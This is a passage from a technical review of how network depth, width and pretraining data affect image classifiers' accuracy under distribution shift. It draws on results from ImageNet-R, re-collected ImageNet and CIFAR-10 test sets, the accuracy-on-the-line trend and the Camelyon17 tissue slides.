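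Real blur gave a similar result to simulated blur. On 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, error fell from 58.7% for ResNet-50 to 54.3% for ResNet-152, while average error over ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs fell from 65% to 58%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose, from 2.2% to 6.1%, but that comparison is less fair because ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen to be hard for a ResNet-50 to classify.

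### Clothing photographs

DeepFashion Remixed tests models on changes in how people photograph clothes. The 48,000 training photographs show medium-sized, partly hidden garments from the side or back, without zoom. Each of the eight out-of-distribution test sets changes one of these attributes.

A photograph can contain several garments, so plain error doesn't fit the task. Instead, the network gives each photograph a score for each of 13 garment types. The measure for skirts, for example, uses a list of all test photographs ranked from highest to lowest skirt score. At each photograph that contains a skirt, precision is the share of photographs so far that contain one. Average precision is the mean of these values. If only two photographs contain skirts and they come first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the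 mean over all garment types. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Gain in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training (ID) | 77.6 | 80.0 | 2.4 |
| Small garments | 39.4 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| Large garments | 73.0 | 75.6 | 2.6 |
| Little or nothing hidden | 51.5 | 52.3 | 0.8 |
| Mostly hidden | 41.2 | 42.0 | 0.8 |
| Not worn by anyone | 50.5 | 57.7 | 7.2 |
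| Worn, different viewpoint | 63.2 | 65.6 | 2.4 |
| Medium zoom | 48.7 | 48.9 | 0.2 |
| Large zoom | 73.3 | 74.4 | 1.1 |
| Average of the eight OOD sets | 55.1 | 57.1 | 2.0 |

ResNet-152 gained 2.4 points on in-distribution data and an average of 2.0 points on out-of-distribution data. These gains closed 11% and 4% of the gap to a perfect score, respectively. Almost half of the out-of-distribution gain comes from the test set of unworn clothes, and the average would be 1.2 points without it.

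Hendrycks and colleagues credit larger models with improving robustness on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and the blurry photographs, but not on DeepFashion Remixed, because they look for OOD gains beyond what better ID performance would explain (effective robustness). From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the gap between ID and OOD error on ImageNet-R narrowed from 56.0 to 51.9 points, while the gap in mAP on the clothing photographs widened slightly, from 22.5 to 22.9. ResNet-152 still does better than ResNet-50 on the shifted clothing photographs, but no better than its ID score would suggest. Training ResNet-50 with AugMix gave almost the same mAP as ResNet-152, at 80.4 ID and 57.3 OOD, so any method that raises ID performance this far may bring about the same OOD gain.

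They also conclude that larger models helped little with geographic shifts, but their experiments don't test this. They trained networks on photographs of North American shop fronts and tested them on French ones, using only ResNet-50 with different kinds of augmentation. A 30-day limit on keeping the images ruled out further comparisons.

### More architectures with the same training data

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured 326 published networks, many of which share a training set. Their OOD score covers five sets of images without normal texture: ImageNet-R, sketches, photographs repainted in artistic styles, edge drawings and silhouettes. They divided a network's accuracy on each set by its clean ImageNet accuracy and took the geometric mean of the five ratios. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives a typical OOD accuracy, which the table below lists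 for networks trained only on the standard ImageNet. Shape bias, in the last column, is the share of decisions that follow the outline when images combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Typical OOD accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69% | 32% | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 | 72% | 32% | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 39% | 0.24 |
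| ResNet-34 | 73% | 40% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 38% | 0.22 |
| ResNet-101 | 77% | 40% | 0.29 |
| ResNet-152 | 78% | 43% | 0.29 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74% | 38% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-169 | 76% | 43% | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-201 | 77% | 45% | 0.27 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 83% | 50% | 0.25 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 84% | 55% | 0.25 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84% | 56% | 0.31 |

In three families, deeper networks again gain more under shift than on clean images. ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 by 2 points on clean images and about 5 on the OOD sets. DenseNet-201 and DenseNet-121 add the same number of channels per layer, but the deeper DenseNet-201 scores 3 points higher on clean images and about 8 higher on the OOD sets. ConvNeXt-S has the same stage widths as ConvNeXt-T but 18 more blocks, and it scores 1 point higher on clean images and about 5 higher on the OOD sets. ConvNeXt-L is as deep as ConvNeXt-S and twice as wide, but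 it scores only about 2 points higher than ConvNeXt-S on the OOD sets.

The rest of the table is less favourable to deeper networks. VGG-19 is no better than VGG-11 on the OOD sets, despite its eight extra layers. ResNet-50 does slightly worse on them than ResNet-18, although it is 6 points more accurate on clean images. ResNet-152 gains 8 points over ResNet-18 on clean images but only about 4 on the OOD sets. Part of the impressive result for networks larger than ResNet-50 may therefore reflect ResNet-50's weak OOD performance. Hesse and colleagues don't report ImageNet-R separately in these scores, so ResNet-50's dip may come from one of the other four sets.

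The score can also vary erratically, because a very low accuracy on one set pulls down the whole geometric mean. In the EfficientNet family, larger models are deeper and wider and take larger images. The score rises from 0.60 for the smallest of the eight models to 0.76 for the fifth, then falls to 0.57 for the largest. ResNets with newer training recipes show hardly any gain from 50 to 152 layers. But their accuracy on corrupted photographs in the same measurements is around 5%, compared with 39% for the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests a fault in the evaluation.

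*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that performance on the WILDS task of classifying land use from satellite images improved from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, but further increases in size did not help.

### Do larger networks rely less on texture?

Larger models and augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, which removes or changes natural textures such as fur and feathers, but not particularly on DeepFashion Remixed, which leaves texture alone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest that larger models and augmentation reduce reliance on texture, though they did not measure this reliance.

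The shape-bias scores give the idea some support. Shape bias rises from 0.22 to 0.29 between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and from 0.22 to 0.27 between DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.53 between parameter count and shape bias, and 0.62 between shape bias and the OOD score.

However, OOD accuracy often rises without any change in shape bias. It rises by about 3 points from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 and about 5 points from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S, while shape bias stays the same. A high shape bias also doesn't guarantee high OOD accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images has a shape bias of 0.64, but its typical OOD accuracy is 26%, compared with 38% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

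Most of the benefit of size seems to be separate from what augmentation provides. Without augmentation, the wider ResNeXt-101 has an error rate on ImageNet-R 6.4 points lower than ResNet-50's. When both use AugMix and DeepAugment, the difference is still 5.3 points (47.9% against 53.2%). The two networks also differ in block design, so size may not explain the whole difference.

The shape-bias test is open to question. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that its images spread one object's texture over the whole picture, including the background, and that this texture often contains pieces of the object's outline. Instead, they removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs in 16 broad categories. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut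 the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes.

On this evidence, ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape. This dependence can change without extra layers, since a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy under the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues did not compare ResNets of different depths, so they did not test whether extra layers reduce reliance on local shape. Reduced reliance on texture explains at most part of why larger networks do better on renditions.

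### Network size and pretraining data

Larger networks are often trained on more data, which can hide the effect of size. One ResNeXt-101 had an ImageNet-R error of 57.5%. The same design had an error of 24.2% when it was trained first on about a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was still out of distribution for that network.

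In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Djolonga, Yung and colleagues varied network size, pretraining data and training length separately. They compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which has about twice as many layers and three times as many channels per layer. They pretrained both on five subsets of ImageNet-21K, from 1.28 million to 13 million images, with five training lengths per subset, from about 113,000 to 1.1 million steps. They then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet and tested it on several out-of-distribution sets, including corrupted photographs, objects in unusual poses and video frames.

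The larger network's error was typically 5–20% lower, in relative terms, than that of a ResNet-50 trained on the same data for the same length of time. The advantage generally grew with more data and longer training. But when the larger network trained for very long on only part of ImageNet-21K, its error could rise again, probably because of overfitting. This happened much less with JFT, another large image collection. The gains were smallest on frames from YouTube videos.

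To find out what the larger network did better, Djolonga and colleagues built a synthetic test set called SI-Score. They cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 uncluttered natural backgrounds, which let them change one property at a time:

- for size, the object sits upright in the centre and covers from 1% to 100% of the image
- for position, an object covering 20% of the image moves across a grid of 441 places
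- for rotation, the object turns in steps of 20 degrees, at four different sizes

The score for position is the accuracy at each place divided by the accuracy at the places where the network did best. This ratio measures how evenly a network performs, separately from its overall accuracy. More pretraining data made both networks' performance more even across positions, sizes and angles, especially for ResNet-101x3. The improvement for size was greatest when objects covered 10–20% of the image. ResNet-152 gained only 0.6 points on small garments in DeepFashion Remixed. It had neither the extra width nor the extra pretraining data, and real clothing photographs are more cluttered than images of pasted objects.

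None of these experiments isolates the effect of depth, because ResNet-101x3 is three times as wide as ResNet-50 as well as deeper. A convolutional layer's weight count is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so tripling both multiplies the weights by nine, while doubling the layers only roughly doubles them. Most of the larger network's additional capacity therefore comes from width.

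Hesse and colleagues include networks from the same pretraining approach whose depth and width vary separately. All four networks below were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the number after the "x" is the width multiplier. The accuracies under shift are again the published scores multiplied by clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Typical OOD accuracy |
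|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 26 million | 80% | 44% | 52% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 44 million | 82% | 50% | 58% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 217 million | 84% | 53% | 58% |
| ResNet-152x2 | 236 million | 85% | 57% | 61% |

Doubling the depth of ResNet-50x1 raised typical OOD accuracy by about 6 points. Tripling its width raised it by as much, but the deeper network had only a fifth as many parameters as the wider one. Tripling the width helped more on clean and corrupted photographs. Doubling the depth raised clean accuracy by only 2 points, so with pretraining data held fixed, depth alone again added more points under shift than on ID data.

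Size also helps ConvNeXt networks more when there is more training data. With standard ImageNet training, going from ConvNeXt-T to the deeper and wider ConvNeXt-L raises typical OOD accuracy from 50% to 56%. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the same change raises it from 57% to 72%. Clean accuracy rises less, by 1 point with standard training and 4 points with ImageNet-21K pretraining.

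## Re-collected test sets and the common trend

Corrupted photographs and cartoons differ obviously from the training images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any difference by collecting new test photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with the original procedures. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new photographs than on the originals. Deeper networks usually beat shallower ones by slightly more percentage points on the new ImageNet set than on the old one, but they eliminated a smaller share of the shallower networks' errors.

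Later work found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy follow a common trend across thousands of models and many kinds of shift. Deeper networks mostly follow that trend, so their gain in out-of-distribution accuracy depends on its slope, which differs between shifts.

### Rebuilding two test sets

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the images following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed each class, as the makers of ImageNet had done.

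They then tested 34 models on the new CIFAR-10 images and 67 on the new ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, and neural networks lost 10 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for 10,000 photographs is about one point. Overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had used for years to choose between designs, is also an unlikely cause. With overfitting, the newest and most accurate models should have gained little on the new photographs, but they gained more there than on the old ones.

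The more likely explanation is that the new photographs are slightly harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool, which differed in how often crowd workers had selected the photographs. In the main version, the average selection rate was 73%, and models lost 11.8 points on average. In the version with the most frequently selected photographs, the average rate was 93%, and models did 2.1 points better than on the original set. The labels were correct in both versions, so a small change in how people filter photographs can move accuracy by 14 points.

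### What a slope above one means

When Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against old accuracy, the models fell close to a straight line on each dataset. In percent, the lines are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet test set comes with about 1.11 points on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for this slope is 1.07 to 1.19, and the interval for the CIFAR-10 slope is 1.63 to 1.76.

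Rewriting the lines in terms of error makes the relative gain easier to see:

CIFAR-10: new error = 1.69 × old error + 3.7

ImageNet: new error = 1.11 × old error + 9.2

The multiplier determines how many percentage points error falls on the new images. The constant makes the relative gain smaller there, because it stays the same as error on the old images falls. At an old ImageNet error of 24%, the new error is 26.6 + 9.2 = 35.8%. A deeper network that removes a tenth of the old errors lowers only the 26.6, by 2.7 points, a relative reduction of 7.4% in the new error.

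Recht and colleagues published every model's accuracy, so we can compare pairs that differ in depth. The TensorFlow networks below are separately trained ResNets of two designs. The SE-ResNets have extra modules that strengthen or weaken whole channels.

| Change in depth (ImageNet) | Point gain, old | Point gain, new | Relative gain, old | Relative gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 9% | 10% |
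| The same, TensorFlow version 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 6% | 5% |
| The same, TensorFlow version 2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 9% | 9% |
| SE-ResNet-50 to SE-ResNet-152 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5% | 4% |
| VGG-11 to VGG-19 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 11% | 9% |
| The same, with batch normalisation | 3.8 | 4.5 | 13% | 11% |
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10% | 7% |

The point gain is larger on the new photographs in six of the seven pairs and equal in the seventh. The relative gain is smaller on the new photographs in five of the pairs.

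### Predicting a deeper network's gain

To predict how much ResNet-152 should gain over ResNet-50 on the new ImageNet photographs, we put their old accuracies of 76.1% and 78.3% into the formula:

1.11 × 76.1 − 20.2 = 64.3

1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7

The predicted gain is 2.4 points, but the actual gain is 3.7 points, from 63.3% to 67.0% accuracy. The table gives the same calculation for each step in depth.

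| Step | Gain on old photographs | Predicted gain on new | Actual gain on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to 34 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-34 to 50 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 to 101 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-101 to 152 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 to 152 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

The prediction is good over the whole range but poor for two of the four steps, both of which involve ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was also unusually weak on drawings and silhouettes.

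On CIFAR-10, the new test set is too small to measure the gains from depth reliably. Going from 32 to 110 layers raised a ResNet's accuracy from 92.5% to 93.5% on the old images, so the line predicts a gain of 1.7 points on the new ones. The actual gain was 0.3 points, from 84.9% to 85.2%, or about six of the 2,000 images. A 44-layer network scored only 84.2% on the new images, lower than the 32-layer one. A 164-layer ResNet of a later design scored 0.8 points higher than a 110-layer one on the old images but 0.6 points lower on the new ones. Each accuracy on the new images has a margin of error of more than 1.5 points, so the results neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

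### The same gains on the probit scale

Most of the difference between the slopes of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points, so the slopes overstate how much better progress carries over on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 models often score above 90% on the old images but around 85% on the new ones, and each further point is harder to gain at the higher accuracy. On the probit scale, which allows for this, the slope is about 1.04 from the weakest CIFAR-10 model to the strongest and about 0.94 from AlexNet to the best ImageNet model.

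By this measure, deeper networks improve almost equally on the original and re-collected ImageNet test sets. The gain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 is 0.26 on both sets, and the gain from VGG-11 to VGG-19 is 0.10 on both.

Recht and colleagues propose a simple model that could explain this, in which each image has a difficulty t, each network has a skill s, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). Difficulty is normally distributed across a test set, with mean m and variance v.

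We can think of the network as succeeding whenever t plus some standard normal noise stays below s. The sum of difficulty and noise is also normal, with mean m and variance v + 1, so the network's accuracy is

Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is (s − m) / √(v + 1), so if extra layers raise the skill s by Δs, accuracy rises by Δs / √(v + 1). This gain does not depend on the mean difficulty m. Harder images lower every network's accuracy, but the gain from depth changes only if difficulty is more or less spread out. We would therefore expect a slope near one if the new photographs are harder on average but about equally varied in difficulty.

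Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation. It assumes that one number measures a network's ability on all images, so a deeper network can't improve on some images and get worse on others.

### Effective robustness

Because more accurate networks usually do better under shift anyway, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated this expected improvement from any further one. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

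ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the common trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. They estimated β by fitting a straight line on the logit scale to models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, and a positive value means it does better under shift than the trend predicts from its standard accuracy.

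Their figures for Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs include the whole ResNet series:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | +0.46 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | +0.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | +0.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | +0.27 |

Effective robustness doesn't rise steadily with depth. It is 1.0 point higher for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-50, so about 1 of the 3.7 points that ResNet-152 gains over ResNet-50 on the new photographs is beyond what the trend predicts. But it is slightly lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18. In other families, it rises from +0.08 to +0.45 between SE-ResNet-50 and SE-ResNet-152, but falls from −0.61 to −0.87 between the 50-layer and 101-layer Wide ResNets.

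Differences in training can change effective robustness about as much as depth does. Taori and colleagues tested several ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without a robustness method, and four of them scored −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. This 1.1-point spread is about as large as the difference in effective robustness between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

Across 204 models, training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it didn't always do so. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of +2.09, although its standard accuracy was only 76.2%. For a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, effective robustness was −0.23.

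As with the clothing photographs, a deeper network can improve under shift without any rise in effective robustness. High effective robustness isn't always good, either. Miller and colleagues show this with a model that sometimes guesses at random. Suppose the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, which is right on 93.5% of old and 85.2% of new images, guesses at random on half of the images. Its accuracies fall to about 52% and 48%. Extending the trend that far down would give only about 31% on the new images, so the damaged network has an effective robustness of some 17 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask whether a method raises accuracy on the shifted data at all, which they call relative robustness.

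### Over 3,000 models

Miller and colleagues tested how far the common trend extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including some on versions saved during training. The models included ResNets, VGG networks and DenseNets of several depths, as well as much older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. For each shift, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, with both axes on the probit scale, and fitted a line.

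The table gives the R² of these lines, which is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A second set of new images (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
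| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Rendered household objects | New textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, how strongly training penalises large weights, the length of training and the number of training images, one at a time. Models moved up or down the line, which still explained 99% of the variation. They found the same on CINIC-10, the foggy images, the rendered objects and the satellite images. Model size here includes width as well as depth. But if neither size nor architecture moves a model off the line, extra layers should help OOD accuracy about as much as any other change that brings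 the same ID gain.

The trend is weaker for wildlife photographs, where the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained among models trained from scratch. Part of this is probably noise, because the score averages over animal species, and many species have ten or fewer test photographs. Pretrained models follow a different line from those trained from scratch, perhaps because ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the training cameras do. Results on tissue slides from a new hospital show no precise trend.

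A high R² is also weak evidence about small differences between networks, because it measures how well the line fits over the whole range of models, from very poor to very good. For shifts such as ImageNet-V2, Miller and colleagues conjecture that every model trained in the standard way lies within 1 percentage point of the trend. Two networks could then deviate by 1 point in opposite directions, and the predicted difference between them would be off by 2 points. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raises ID accuracy by only 1.3 points. The trend is therefore reliable for large improvements but not precise enough to show whether 50 more layers help slightly more or slightly less under shift than on validation data.

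### Why a perfect correlation allows unequal gains

Even if every model lay exactly on the line, ID and OOD gains could differ greatly. A perfect correlation lets one calculate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, but the result still depends on the line's slope and height.

Suppose a deeper network lowers ID error from 10% to 8%, a gain of 0.12 on the probit scale. The three shifts below are invented, each with an R² of 1.

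| Line on the probit scale | OOD error | Point gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, intercept −0.4 | 18.9% → 15.7% | 3.2 | 17% |
| Slope 0.5, intercept −0.5 | 44.4% → 42.0% | 2.4 | 5% |
| Slope 0.2, intercept −0.1 | 43.8% → 42.8% | 1.0 | 2% |

The same network gains 3.2 points under one shift and 1.0 under another. With a slope of 0.5, the OOD gain is half the ID gain on the probit scale but larger in percentage points. If the slope were negative, the deeper network would do worse on OOD data, even with an R² of 1.

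### A theorem for the straight line

Miller and colleagues prove that a nearly straight line must appear in one simple setting. Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each example x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. The vector μ points from the midpoint between the classes towards the +1 class, so the label affects x only along this direction.

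The shifted data have a new mean vector μ′ and a new standard deviation σ′:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

- α is the factor by which the shift strengthens or weakens the useful signal
- Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β is how far the class means move in that direction
- γ is the factor by which the shift increases or reduces the noise

A linear classifier gives each example the score θᵀx and predicts the class from its sign. The weights θ come from the training data alone. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

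|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

where acc_D and acc_D′ are the classifier's ID and OOD accuracy. On the probit scale, all such classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope α/γ, and they lie closer to it as d grows.

The reason is fairly short. A prediction is correct when yθᵀx is positive. This quantity is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is positive is Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), so on the probit scale

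ID accuracy = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

After the shift, μ′ replaces μ and γσ replaces σ:

OOD accuracy = (α/γ) × ID accuracy + (β/(γσ)) × θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

The last factor, θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, measures how closely the random direction Δ aligns with θ. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this factor is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 dimensions, it is about 0.003, so the last term nearly vanishes.

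In this setting, a better classifier has weights that line up better with μ. Its OOD gain on the probit scale is α/γ times its ID gain. If the shift weakens the signal to 70% and leaves the noise unchanged, as in Miller and colleagues' simulation, the OOD gain is 70% of the ID gain. The gains are equal only if signal and noise change by the same factor. In the simulation, nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line. The proof covers only linear methods, so it shows how a common trend can arise but doesn't explain why ResNets follow one.

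### What breaks the line

The proof requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who chooses the shift after seeing the models can align Δ with a model's weights, and the last term is then no longer small. Pretraining on other data can also break the independence, because that data may contain information about the shift. Pretrained models can then lie above the line, much as some models trained on extra data have positive effective robustness.

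The noise also has to keep its shape. Suppose the training data vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Σ. The ID accuracy of a linear classifier on the probit scale is then θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ). If the shift adds independent noise of variance τ² to every pixel, it becomes

θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + τ²‖θ‖²)

The new term lowers accuracy most for classifiers that rely on directions in which the training data hardly vary, because the added noise there is large compared with the original variation. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy can therefore have very different OOD accuracy. If the shift instead multiplies all of Σ by a constant, every classifier's accuracy shrinks by the same factor on the probit scale, and the linear trend returns.

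Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. When they added independent Gaussian noise to the test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy (R² of 0.44). With noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93 for the same models. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the matched noise forms smooth patches, while independent noise looks like grain. The mathematics for linear classifiers thus correctly predicts which noise breaks the trend for real networks. It doesn't explain why trends were straighter on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, and Miller and colleagues leave that question open.

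A deeper network's gain on in-distribution data is therefore a poor predictor of its gain under grainy noise, at least on small images.

### Bends, reversals and averages

The slope can change sharply even within one test set. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for highly accurate models each further point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 should therefore add almost nothing on ImageNet-A, despite an ID gain of 3.5 points. The change in slope comes from how the makers selected the photographs, but it shows that a slope measured on one range of models may not hold on another.

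The trend can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trains models on coloured handwritten digits, where the colour is a misleading clue to the label, and gives some training images wrong labels. The test images have correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were. The same reversal appeared on satellite images.

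It depended on the models fitting the wrong labels completely. When training stopped before that point, the usual positive trend remained. This could matter for depth because extra layers make it easier to fit every training label, and the deeper CIFAR-10 ResNets described earlier make no training errors. On data with many wrong labels and a misleading clue, a deeper network might therefore do worse under shift even as its validation error falls.

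A third problem is that a straight line for average accuracy can hide a group of images on which better ID models do worse. Suppose that on 90% of the OOD images each point of ID accuracy brings 1.2 points, and on the other 10% it costs 1 point. The slope for the average is

0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.98

Even if all models lie exactly on the common trend line and the average gain from extra layers looks almost equal to the in-distribution gain, a deeper network that gains 5 points of in-distribution accuracy can have a 5-point higher error rate on a tenth of the images.

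Miller and colleagues' satellite results partly answer this objection. Their OOD accuracy is the accuracy in the worst region, usually Africa, and still follows ID accuracy closely. But this check works only for groups that researchers have already identified, such as regions. If the images that models classify poorly share no label, neither the average nor the worst-region accuracy will reveal them.

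## Tissue slides from a new hospital

The common trend of OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy does not hold on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Networks with the same ID accuracy range from almost perfect to no better than guessing on the new slides, and the accuracy of two training runs of the same network can differ by more than most gains from depth. In some experiments, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

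### The Camelyon17 task

Camelyon17-WILDS, part of the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, contains about 450,000 patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels, and the task is to predict whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour tissue. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, and another 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides serve as ID validation data. The fourth hospital supplies a second validation set, and the fifth supplies the test set of 85,054 patches. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Most of the variation between hospitals comes from differences in how laboratories stain the tissue before scanning it.

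Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 ten times with different seeds:

| Source of the patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (ID) | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital (OOD test) | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

They stopped each run at its best result on the fourth hospital's patches, which may be why even the ID accuracy varies so much.

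Accuracy is lower on the fifth hospital's patches partly because the model wasn't trained on any slides from that hospital. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data, mean accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) trained a separate linear classifier for each hospital and tested it on the other four. It attributes most of the drop in accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in how the labels depend on them.

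### Equal ID accuracy, unequal OOD accuracy

Miller and colleagues trained many architectures on the same data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. A linear fit on ID accuracy explained only 40% of the variation in OOD accuracy, compared with more than 99% on the re-collected photographs.

To test whether seeds were responsible, they trained each model ten times and averaged the results. This should reduce the variation from seeds by a factor of √10, but R² stayed almost the same. Some architectures therefore seem to do consistently better than others at the new hospital, for reasons that ID accuracy doesn't capture.

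Miller and colleagues also tried two changes to training:

| Training method | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Pretraining did not restore the trend. The colour changes, which imitate differences in staining, largely restored it and also raised average OOD accuracy. This suggests that much of the spread comes from how each model responds to unfamiliar stains. But all the models trained with colour changes had fairly high ID accuracy, so the trend may not hold for weaker ones. Stopping training early, at the best ID validation accuracy, also raised R² for the averaged runs to 0.77, and Miller and colleagues don't know why.

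Another possible cause is that the test patches are too alike, since they come from only ten slides. Miller and colleagues simulated this with images of aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR-10, but did not test it on tissue. They filled a test set of 10,000 images with altered copies of a limited number of originals from each class. With one or two originals per class, the trend was very poor. With a hundred or more, it was much clearer, and R² reached 0.94. Repetition in the training data did less harm. R² was 0.89 even with two originals per class.

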